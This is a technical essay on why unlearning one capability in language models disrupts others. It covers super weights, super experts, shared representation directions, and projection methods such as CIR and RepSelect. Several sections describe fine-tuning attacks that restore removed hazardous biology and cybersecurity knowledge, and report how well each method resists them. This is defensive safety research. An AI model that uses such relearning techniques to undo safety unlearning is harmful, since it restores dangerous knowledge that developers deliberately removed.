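If the input has a spike at coordinate $c$ and the output has one at coordinate $r$, the weight $W_{rc}$ connects them.

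In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model whose language part descends from LLaMA2-7B. They found two super weights, in rows 1415 and 2533 of an early down-projection. LLaMA2-7B has its massive activations in the same two coordinates, which links super weights directly to massive activations.

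Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, disrupted the same mechanism one step earlier. In the layer where massive activations first form, they zeroed the weights feeding the five MLP neurons that are most active at the start-of-text token. In Llama-3.1-405B, these weights are about 0.00004% of all parameters. Zeroing them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1.41 to 1,786 and lowered average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks from 81.3% to 38.1%, which is close to guessing.

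They also tried the reverse, keeping the weights for those five neurons and zeroing everything else in the same two matrices. Perplexity rose only to 2.47, and accuracy stayed at 76.4%. The main function of that MLP therefore seems to be producing the massive activation. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that a few units matter disproportionately. Some models resist the attack better. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the weights for Mixtral's top 50 neurons, its performance dropped considerably but didn't break down completely.

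In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the super-weight test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. For five models, they used the coordinates Yu and colleagues had published. For the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections.

| Model | Choice of weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
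|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Published | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Published | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | Published | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | Published | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Largest | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
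| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Largest | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Largest | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing super weights isn't universal. Their experiment can't support that, because they tested the second group of models differently. A weight adds $W_{rc}x_c$ to the output, so its contribution depends on its input as well as its size. In a made-up example, a weight of 0.8 with an input of 500 adds 400, whereas a weight of 1.2 with an input of 0.2 adds 0.24. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, at 1.20 against 0.83, but zeroing the Qwen weights does nothing. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that searching for activation spikes may find critical weights that a ranking by size misses.

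Other groups have found critical units in most of these "unaffected" models or their close relatives. Su and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B for spikes and found four super weights. Zeroing them made the model answer a simple equation with repeated, meaningless fragments. Ji and colleagues' 90 channels are in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues disabled Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by intervening on 11 neurons and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B by intervening on four. Gemma-2-9B-it is the only "unaffected" model without such a finding for itself or a close relative. Some models may still have no super weights, since Owen and colleagues found several in which zeroing the massive activations changed almost nothing.

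In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Guessing would score about 25%. To answer correctly, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones, and apparently it often can even when its predictions are very poor. No single measure reliably shows whether a capability is gone, since perplexity can rise sharply while some knowledge remains measurable, and Qwen3-8B's benchmark scores can collapse while its perplexity hardly changes.

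### Super experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the critical unit can be an entire expert. Su and colleagues call an expert "super" if it is in a layer where massive activations form and the largest value in its output is both in the top 0.5% for all experts and more than a tenth of the largest value in the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts out of 6,144, one in each of three consecutive early layers. Their largest output values are 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest for any expert is 63.5. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct has one super expert out of 256, and DeepSeek-R1 has ten out of 15,677.

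Removing the three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations and raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86. Attention to the first token fell by around 90% in most layers. Removing random experts made no difference, even when they came from the same layers. Removing three experts in the last layer that also produce very large outputs raised perplexity only to 8.71, which suggests that a large output matters only if later layers depend on it.

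Removing the super experts hurt performance much more on some kinds of test than on others. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77.8% to 56.0% on MMLU and from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across three models tested this way, average accuracy fell by 22–27% of its original value. With reasoning on, the same Qwen model fell from 88.0% to 1.4% on harder mathematics and from 80% to zero on a competition exam. DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, though its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Both models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. It seems that a model without its super experts can often still recognize a right answer but cannot sustain long reasoning.

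Three groups have damaged Mixtral in different ways, so their results can be compared on the same model. Removing its super expert cut average accuracy from 67.8% to 49.4%. Zeroing the weights for 50 neurons in one expert lowered performance but did not cause total failure. Ji and colleagues reduced every score to zero and raised perplexity into the thousands by damaging 151 channels. Differences in scoring explain some of this variation, but perplexity also differed, since removing the super expert raised it only from 3.84 to 6.23.

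The keystone set therefore probably includes more than the machinery behind massive activations. Ji and colleagues' selection method also suggests this, because they measured activity only on tokens that the model generated, while massive activations mostly occur at the first token of the input. The keystone channels are also spread across attention and MLPs throughout the network, whereas super weights and super experts cluster in a few layers. The phrase "a few critical units" may refer to several different things.

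### Training only the critical units

If these units matter so much, training them alone might be an efficient way to change a model. Two groups have tried this and got opposite results.

Ji and colleagues trained each of two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics solutions, once in full and once with every weight outside the keystone channels frozen. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct improved from 29.3% to 50.3% on GSM8K with keystone-only training, and to 45.0% with full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keystone-only training raised the score on another mathematics benchmark, MATH500, from 49.6% to 51.2%, while full training lowered it to 31.4%. Full training also lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 62.5%, compared with 69.8% after keystone-only training. In a separate test on recognizing unsafe requests, the 8B model scored 82.8% with keystone-only training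 and 75.7% with full training.

Subramanian and colleagues trained only the super weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 super weights instead of 100 didn't help, and neither did adding the neighbours of each one, for up to 36,864 weights in total. OLMo-7B failed in the same way. But training 4,096 random weights in the same down-projections of OLMo-1B raised accuracy to 64.2%. Low-rank training, which adjusts every entry of a matrix through two much smaller matrices, reached 68.8% on the same model.

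These experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Ji and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama, 1B and 8B, instruction-tuned | OLMo, 1B and 7B |
| Trained parts | Whole channels in attention and MLPs | Single weights, mainly in down-projections |
| Number of weights | About 86,000 and 369,000 | 100 to 36,864 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Training examples | 10,000 | 2,251 |
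| Random units as a control | None | One run, OLMo-1B only |

The learning rate could matter a lot. With the optimizer both groups used, it roughly sets how far each weight moves per step, and the OLMo steps were five times as large. If a weight multiplies an input 200 times the usual size, moving it by a given amount changes the output 200 times as much. Super-weight training changed the selected weights by 8.2% on average and by up to 30.9%. Subramanian and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which large activations lead to large gradients and ever larger errors. Their measurements give this only mixed support. If they are right, the loss should curve much more sharply at super weights than at random ones, but in the model they checked it curved slightly less sharply, with a median ratio of 0.86. Nobody has tried the same training with smaller steps.

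It is also unclear which weights they trained, because they describe choosing them by size in one place and using Yu and colleagues' coordinates in another. Their replication lists only two published super weights for each OLMo model, so most of the 100 or more trained weights must have come from elsewhere. If the trained weights were simply the largest, the experiment mainly shows that training a model's largest weights in isolation gives poor results.

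The keystone result is also weak for the 8B model, where the improvement on MATH500 is eight more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Full training made that model much worse, so a method that changes very little would look good by comparison. The gains in the 1B model are too large to dismiss this way, but they can't be attributed to the keystone channels in particular without a run on random channels, especially since the random weights in OLMo-1B also improved on their starting point.

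The reported size of the changes is also puzzling. Ji and colleagues give an average change of about 0.00000005 per keystone weight in the 8B model, hundreds of times smaller than one full step at their learning rate. Either these weights hardly moved, which makes the gains hard to explain, or the average includes many frozen weights.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because training whole channels in small steps can work even if training isolated large weights in larger steps can ruin a model. Neither result shows that training critical units is a particularly good way to teach a model something new. Testing that would require comparing keystone channels, super weights and random units of equal size in the same model, at the same learning rate.

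### What the view predicts for capability removal

None of these groups tried to remove a single capability, so the predictions here are inferences from their results.

If critical units are the main obstacle, collateral damage should appear suddenly. A removal method could raise the forget loss for a while with little effect on other tasks, but once it disturbed a critical unit, every task would fail together. The damage should also depend little on subject matter, so removing virology would hurt French grammar and immunology about equally.

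When Li and colleagues removed knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security from language models, the worst unintended losses were in closely related subjects. Critical units can't easily explain this pattern, because damage to them should affect unrelated subjects too. They better explain the cases in which gradient ascent wrecks a whole model, although a method that changes every weight without limit could cause such damage in many ways.

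If this view is right, the problem should also be easy to avoid, because a developer could find the critical units in advance and freeze them. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the 30 keystone channels would leave more than 99.99% of the weights free to change. Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning method should spare critical units even without freezing, because it targets specialized neurons. If a method still caused widespread damage with the critical units frozen and their inputs intact, something else must be causing the damage.

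These experiments don't show that removing one capability must damage all the others. Zeroing the critical units shows that each task needs them, but not that they contain what the model knows about each task. The 30 keystone channels hold about 123,000 of the model's 8 billion weights, far too few to store everything it can do. "Carry" can only mean that every capability passes through these units, much as every appliance in a house depends on the same fuse box, and an appliance can be removed without touching the fuse box. The critical units are an obstacle to removing virology only if removing it requires changing them, and no experiment here tests that.

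## The view that sharing is spread across whole representations

A removal method might damage every task even if it disturbs no critical unit. Training on one text changes weights that the model also uses for other texts, and the change affects each of those texts to the extent that its internal vectors point the same way as the first text's. On this view, the obstacle is a set of directions that many inputs share, which needn't line up with any one neuron or coordinate. Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang made the fullest case for this view in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), where they also proposed a way to keep updates out of the shared directions.

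### How an update reaches other inputs

Take one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP, which turns an input vector $a$ into $Wa$. To unlearn a text, the training procedure computes a gradient $g$, the direction in which the output should move to raise the loss. It then adds to $W$ the product

$$\Delta W = \eta\, g\, a^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If a different input $b$ now passes through the altered matrix, the output is

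$$(W + \Delta W)\,b = Wb + \eta\,(a\cdot b)\,g$$

The output for $b$ moves in the same direction $g$, by an amount proportional to the dot product $a\cdot b$. The effect on $b$'s loss depends on how sensitive that loss is to movement along $g$. If $g_b$ is the gradient for $b$, the loss changes by about $\eta\,(a\cdot b)(g\cdot g_b)$. Two texts therefore interfere only if both their activations and their gradients overlap.

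Suppose that $a$ and $b$ both contain the same mean vector, of length 10, plus a private part of length 3. The private parts are at right angles to the mean and to each other. Then $a\cdot b$ is 100 and $a\cdot a$ is 109, so an update computed from $a$ moves the output for $b$ 92% as far as the output for $a$. This ratio is also the cosine between $a$ and $b$. Subtracting the mean from $a$ before computing the update makes the dot product with $b$ zero, so the output for $b$ doesn't change. The model still processes both inputs as usual, because the subtraction is used only to compute the update.

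The subtraction also reduces the effect on $a$ itself from 109 to 9, so the step has to be about 12 times as large to achieve the same forgetting. Close neighbours of $a$ are only partly protected. If a third input's private part has a cosine of 0.5 with that of $a$, its output moves 96% as far as $a$'s before the subtraction and 50% as far afterwards.

One very large coordinate could create a shared direction on its own, which links this view to the previous one. For example, two unrelated vectors with 4,096 coordinates of about 0.2 in magnitude have a cosine close to zero. If one coordinate is set to 60 in both, the cosine rises to about 0.96. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Sondej and Yang did not test it. Outlier features are better candidates for such a coordinate than massive activations, because outlier features are large on many tokens.

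A shared direction can be spread across many coordinates without being large in any of them. For example, a mean vector of length 10 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has a magnitude of only about 0.16 in each. A search for unusually active units would miss such a direction, and freezing the 30 keystone channels in Llama-3.1-8B wouldn't protect it.

### Which facts overlap

Sondej and Yang measured this kind of overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. They computed the update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the updates for other statements:

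| Statement | Cosine with the Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| Napoleon was French | 12% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) describes the first result as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris. That wording is a little too strong, because the paper confirms that the comparison involved no unlearning run. It compared only the directions of the updates, which predicts what a small step would do. An earlier progress report from the same project, *Unlearning Needs to Be More Selective*, gives a figure of about 75% for Rome and suggests that the model mostly forgets how to understand the word "capital".

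The Portuguese sentence states the same fact with the same answer, yet its update overlaps less with the original update than the sodium sentence's does. A plain update would therefore damage the Madrid fact while leaving the Paris fact largely intact in Portuguese. Much of what the English sentences share seems to be their form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) supports this. After unlearning, training on sentences with a similar structure restored the forgotten material more effectively than training on the same topic did. The structurally similar sentences also had more similar representations and gradients.

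Unlearning experiments show a matching pattern of damage. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorted evaluation texts into three groups by their distance from the forget set. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value in the nearest group, 3.80 in the middle and 2.42 in the farthest. The order was the same for every combination of model and method. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise finds larger losses on retained examples whose representations are closer to the forget set. In *GONE* (2026), the gap in answer probability between the most and least similar quarters of the retained facts was about 10%.

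Dolgova and Stich derive a similar pattern for a method that assigns random labels to the forgotten examples. Apart from the general shrinkage of the weights, the method damages a retained example only through the part of its vector that lies in the space spanned by the forgotten ones. Training on the retained examples as well can repair the damage to them, but it doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on new examples nearby. A model can therefore perform well on the retain set even when its performance on similar material outside the set has worsened.

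Critical units can't easily explain this dependence on distance, but they may still contribute to the damage. Perplexity more than doubled even in the farthest group, so part of the damage was general. A large shared mean would cause general damage, and disturbing a critical unit might too.

Similarity could also be a proxy for something else, such as how difficult a text is. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) links lower similarity between forget and retain gradients to less collateral damage, but it compares models at different stages of training, which differ in other ways too. Wybitul and colleagues provide better causal evidence. They deliberately varied entanglement and found up to about four times less damage in the least entangled models.

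### Why the forgotten material comes back

The same arithmetic could explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. An attacker who lacks the forgotten facts can fine-tune the model on other facts from the same field. Those updates also change the model along the shared directions, so they repair the damage there for every input, including the forgotten facts. They hardly change the unshared parts, but if unlearning worked mainly by damaging what is shared, the attacker doesn't need to change them.

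Sondej and Yang tested this with 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, all on computer-security facts, and attacked every resulting model in the same way. For each run, they recorded the accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then let the unlearning continue. The attacks never restored accuracy above that recorded level. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 55% to 40% by the 0.1% mark and then to 28%, an attack might restore it to 40% at most.

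This result is striking, but 0.1% shouldn't be treated as a general limit. Sondej and Yang chose it by trial and error as the highest value at which the pattern held, and all 50 runs used variants of their own method. Later results also show that durable forgetting can come with much more disruption. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi relaxed the limit on how far the model's predictions could drift on ordinary text, in steps over a hundredfold range. The probability of hazardous answers after an attack fell from 7.7% under the strictest limit to 0.5% under the loosest. The extra forgetting therefore lasted, but at the loosest limit the model's MMLU score had also dropped from 71.3% to 49.4%, leaving it barely useful.

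Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more precise account. They find the principal components of a model's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order. Unlearning changes the top few components most, and those are also the ones that an attack restores most completely, often by more than 90%. Under a simplified model in which training has only linear effects, they derive the share recovered along component $k$ as

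$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of attack steps and $c$ is a constant. Compare two components, one with 100 times the variance of the other. By the time the attacker has recovered 90% of the change along the first, they will have recovered only about 2% along the second.

On this account, whether forgetting can be reversed depends on where the update goes. Disruption is often a sign that the update went into shared directions, but it doesn't itself make forgetting reversible.

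### Removing the shared directions from the update

The simplest approach would be to find the coordinates or weights responsible for the overlap and leave them out of the update. Sondej and Yang tried this with the Paris example. They used the Italian capital to find weights that a removal would disrupt, then checked whether protecting those weights would also spare Madrid. This prevented some of the damage but not all of it, because the affected weights weren't quite the same for Italy and Spain. The damage fell along whole rows and columns of the matrix, as expected if each update is an activation times a gradient. Leaving entire rows and columns out of the update cut the ratio of unwanted to wanted forgetting from 33% to 5%.

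Even zeroing coordinates was too coarse, which the researchers attribute to superposition. A model can represent more features than it has coordinates by giving each feature its own direction. Each coordinate then helps encode several features, so zeroing coordinates can't delete one feature without affecting others.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, a shared feature points along (0.8, 0.6), and a private feature points along (−0.6, 0.8). An activation with 10 units of the shared feature and 3 of the private one is then (6.2, 8.4). Zeroing the larger coordinate leaves (6.2, 0), which still contains almost 5 units of the shared feature and changes the private feature from 3 units to about −3.7. Projection instead subtracts everything along the shared direction and leaves exactly 3 units of the private feature. A real model has more features than coordinates, so the features can't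 all be at right angles, and projection will also remove a little of what it should keep.

In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues argue that another approach, scoring each parameter by its importance to the forget set, fails because of superposition. A parameter that serves several features can't belong exclusively to any one of them.

CIR applies projection to both halves of the update. For each MLP it trains, it collects the input activations and the output gradients produced by the forget texts. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and the principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of each collection. For an activation $a$, it first removes the mean direction and then the top $k$ components:

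$$a' = a - \frac{(a\cdot\mu)\,\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The method treats the gradients the same way and computes the weight update from what is left. Sondej and Yang settled on removing 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though anything between 12 and 48 worked about equally well. Removing only the mean worked poorly, so a single common vector does not fully describe what is shared. The components shift as the weights change, so Sondej and Yang recompute them after every pass through the forget set.

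The filter works with any unlearning loss. They pair it with one that pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original value:

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(m\cdot m_0)}{\text{average of } \lVert m_0\rVert^2}$$

Here $m$ is the current output, $m_0$ is the original one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the pressure to push the two apart stops once they are at right angles. This worked best in layers 6 to 12 of the model's 32. The method leaves out the start-of-text token, because breaking its representation would disrupt every text. This fits the evidence on attention sinks, and it means the method already avoids the one position where a critical unit would be easiest to damage. The method also trains on a retain set to keep the residual stream close to its original state.

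### Results on hazardous knowledge

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They wrote three short sentences for each fact and had the model unlearn those sentences. They then fine-tuned the model on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and measured its accuracy on the other 20%.

The two baselines were Gradient Difference, which is gradient ascent with retain-set training, and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the residual stream away from its original direction. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither baseline reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed the baselines a 3% rise. CIR still reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the better baseline in biology, and 30 times as much in computer security.

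Those multiples are less impressive than they sound, because when a baseline has almost no effect, a small change in its score changes the ratio a lot. If CIR lowers accuracy by 32 points, the ratio is 80 against a baseline that lowers it by 0.4 points and 32 against one that lowers it by 1 point. The NeurIPS abstract for the same work reports ratios of 30 and 6.

A smaller comparison in the paper is more informative because it isolates the projection filter's effect. With the loss on Wikipedia text allowed to rise by 0.5% and no retain training, Circuit Breakers left computer-security accuracy at 57.2% after an attack. Adding the filter lowered this to 43.7%, and then switching to the new loss lowered it to 37.4%, so the filter accounted for much of the reduction.

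Xiao, Xu and colleagues have since repeated the test independently. They stopped each method when accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the amount of forgetting is roughly equal. These are their results for biology:

| Method | MMLU | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | – | 64.0% | – |
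| RMU | 45.5% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 1.0% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| MLP breaking | 58.7% | 36.4% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 0.1% | 22.1% | 29.7% |

This is strong evidence that shared directions cause most of the general damage. With the same loss, the filter reduced the rise needed to forget the biology facts from 36% to 0.1%. RMU improved almost as much, although its forgetting remained easy to reverse. Avoiding disruption and making forgetting last are evidently separate problems, even if one method can sometimes solve both.

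In computer security, accuracy after the attack was 55.8% for MLP breaking without CIR and 37.2% with it, so a fair amount of knowledge returned even with CIR. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of these questions are easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest.

Both studies measured recovery on very few questions. Sondej and Yang used a fifth of their main test set, about 22 biology questions and 33 computer-security questions, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues used about 29 and 41. Each question therefore changes a score by two to five percentage points. The drop from 58.8% to 29.7% is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points mean little.

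### Rival projection methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues also proposed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the top components inside the loss function so that changes along them no longer reduce the loss. CIR leaves the loss unchanged and filters the resulting update.

On its own, MCU helped only slightly. It lowered RMU's biology accuracy after an attack from 49.8% to 48.7%, and the model was still badly damaged. Combined with CIR and MLP breaking, MCU lowered accuracy after an attack from 29.7% to 26.4% in biology and from 37.2% to 31.6% in computer security. Each gain amounts to one or two questions, but MCU also helped on a third set of facts, the dates of historical events.

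A control experiment showed that it matters which directions the method removes. In computer security, removing the top 32 components gave 31.6%, while removing 32 middle components gave 36.9% and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%. CIR with MLP breaking transferred reasonably well to Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, where biology accuracy after an attack was 33.3% and 35.5%, respectively.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues are less convinced by the original explanation for CIR's success. They found that even with the filter, most of the change in the MLPs' outputs was along the top components, which CIR is supposed to avoid damaging. They suggest that CIR may work because removing common activations and gradients confines its update to directions where the attacker's loss is almost flat. An attacker's training changes weights slowly in those directions and quickly where the loss curves steeply. This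 argument assumes that the components CIR removes line up with the steeply curved directions, but it would explain the results without requiring the model's representations to change only in private directions.

RepSelect, the successor to CIR by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, has been tested more broadly. It sums the weight gradients over the whole forget set, shrinks rather than deletes the strongest directions in that total, and makes a single update. They tested it on three models and five datasets, giving every method 30 tuning runs and the same limit on disruption. RepSelect beat the best of five rival methods in all 15 combinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave hazardous biology answers a probability of 16.8% after an attack. The best rival lowered this to 14.8% and RepSelect to 3.8%, while RepSelect's MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points.

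In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components of the forget-set activations accounted for 36% of the variance on retained text. Of the part of each update that fell within the analysed components, those 50 received 34% in an attacker's fine-tuning, 33–41% in four rival unlearning methods, and about 6% in RepSelect. Confining unlearning to a single lower band of components generally produced deeper forgetting that was harder to reverse than confining it to a higher band.

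They interpret the top components as holding shared content and the bottom ones as holding content specific to the forget set. Their measurements only partly support this. The top ten components vary 4.3 times as much on forget text as on retained text, relative to the total variance of each, while the ratio for components 300 to 400 is only 1.4, so by this measure the top components are more specific to the forget set.

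Avoiding them can still make sense because damage and forgetting grow at different rates. In a model that already predicts retained text well, a small change tends to raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, and these effects roughly cancel. The remaining damage grows with the square of the change, while forgetting grows in proportion to it.

Suppose one direction has a forgetting signal of 4 and a damage factor of 16, and another has a signal of 1 and a factor of 1. A plain gradient step moves 4 units along the first direction and 1 along the second, producing 17 units of forgetting and 257 of damage. Dividing each signal by its damage factor gives an adjusted step of 0.25 and 1, which produces 2 units of forgetting and 2 of damage. When both steps are scaled to produce one unit of forgetting, the plain step does 0.89 units of damage and the adjusted step does 0.50. The adjusted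 step relies less on the first direction, even though that direction has the stronger signal.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi make a version of this argument, which led them to a better method. CIR and the main version of RepSelect look for directions that are common in the forget texts and assume these are irrelevant. The version they now recommend looks for directions that are common in the retained text and shrinks them by roughly their variance there. It makes sense to measure directly what a developer wants to protect, since frequency in the forget texts was only a stand-in for it. On facts about famous people in Qwen3.5-9B, the new version lowered the answer probability after an attack to 23.8%, versus 37.5% with the forget texts.

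### From facts to capabilities

Most of this evidence concerns facts with short answers. The WMDP questions came from a version of the benchmark that already excluded questions about skills. Sondej and Yang also dropped every question with an answer of 60 characters or more, and any that Llama-3.1-8B answered worse than chance. They kept the forget sentences free of unnecessary text, which greatly reduced disruption. A developer starting from ordinary virology papers won't have such clean material, and covering a whole field would take orders of magnitude more facts.

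The filter also limits what the method can remove. In the biology data, the strongest directions correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", while weaker ones respond to details such as a reverse-genetics system for one strain of rotavirus. Editing only the weaker directions will delete particular facts but leave a general understanding of viruses. That suits a developer who wants to keep ordinary biology. But if the dangerous capability depends on general skill, or if the model can rebuild the missing facts from its remaining knowledge, projection preserves part of what the developer wanted to remove.

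Tendencies such as flattery or cruelty are even harder to remove, because the relevant representations may be common across many texts. Sondej and Yang therefore expected CIR to work poorly on them. RepSelect partly addresses this by first training a temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, so that the update can target it. It outperformed the competing methods, but the results were modest. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the probability of harmful responses about animal abuse from 15.6% to 12.8%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 17.8%, above its original level.

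It is also unclear how well these methods preserve knowledge closely related to what they remove. Wikipedia text and MMLU mostly measure distantly related knowledge, which the arithmetic suggests is the easiest to preserve. In one closer test, a model unlearned with RepSelect continued passages of ordinary biology text and matched 30.8% of the words in the originals, compared with 31.3% before unlearning. That is encouraging, but ordinary biology is still much less closely related to the removed material than, for example, the benign half of a paper on anthrax.

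## The view that capabilities can be separated after training

Removing one capability would be much easier if training had already given each capability its own units, because a developer would only have to find those units and switch them off. The evidence for this view comes from experiments that search for neurons or directions specific to one kind of task, remove them, and check whether performance on other tasks drops.

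### Selective pruning

Pochinkov began testing this idea in 2023 by deleting neurons from open models to see whether they could lose the ability to program but keep their other abilities. The first method compared how often each MLP neuron was active on code and on other text. In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots developed it into selective pruning, which scores neurons by the ratio of their importance on the forget set to their importance on the retain set.

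The choice of score strongly affects which units are pruned first. Suppose a shared unit has an average activation of 50 on both the forget and retain sets, while a specialist has 4 on the forget set and 0.2 on the retain set. Ranking by raw activation on the forget set puts the shared unit first, and zeroing it might wreck the model. Ranking by the ratio of forget-set to retain-set activation puts the specialist first, with a ratio of 20 compared with 1 for the shared unit. Ranking by the difference is less safe than ranking by the ratio. A shared unit at 60 on the forget set and 50 on the retain set has a difference of 10, compared with 3.8 for the specialist, so it would be pruned first even though its ratio is only 1.2.

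Ratios also have a weakness, because a nearly inactive unit can score very high. For example, a unit at 0.01 on the forget set and 0.0001 on the retain set has a ratio of 100. Adding 0.01 to the denominator lowers this to about 1 and leaves the specialist at about 19.

Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Further removal was less selective, and an 80% fall on code came with a 20% fall on general text. Perplexity on code rose 64-fold when perplexity on general text doubled. The removal was clearly selective, but a model whose perplexity on general text has doubled is badly damaged.

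The decline was fairly gradual, with no sign of the sudden collapse that follows zeroing critical units. Ranking units by a ratio score tends to mean that the critical ones are zeroed late.

MLP neurons were usually more specialized than attention neurons. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy drops on code and on general text was 59.6 points with MLP pruning and 28.4 with attention pruning. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pythia was the only one of the four language-model families trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make capabilities harder to separate, because a network trained with missing neurons might develop backups for them. They now suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialized, but this is only a guess, because the models also differ in other ways.

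They also pruned 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in LLaMA 2 7B to stop it writing toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while the MMLU score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. There wasn't much toxicity to remove, though, and they didn't test whether retraining brings a pruned ability back.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Larger models provide better evidence. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. Humans use a different brain network for each domain, and the researchers tested whether the models had developed a similar division.

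Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron $n$ by attribution patching:

$$s_n = \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a_n}$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the original problem, $a_n(x')$ is its activation on the altered one, and $\Delta$ measures how much higher the model scores the original answer than the altered one. The product estimates how much that difference would change if the neuron took its value from the altered problem. A neuron whose activation goes from 1 to 3, with a gradient of 0.5, scores 1. A neuron whose activation is 50 on both problems scores zero, however much the model depends on it, so this method misses constant shared units, as the ratio does.

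They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with the values from the altered problems while the model worked on a different task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5% when they didn't. Specificity, the ratio of these two drops, was therefore about ten, but it varied widely:

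| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 10.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 3.9 |

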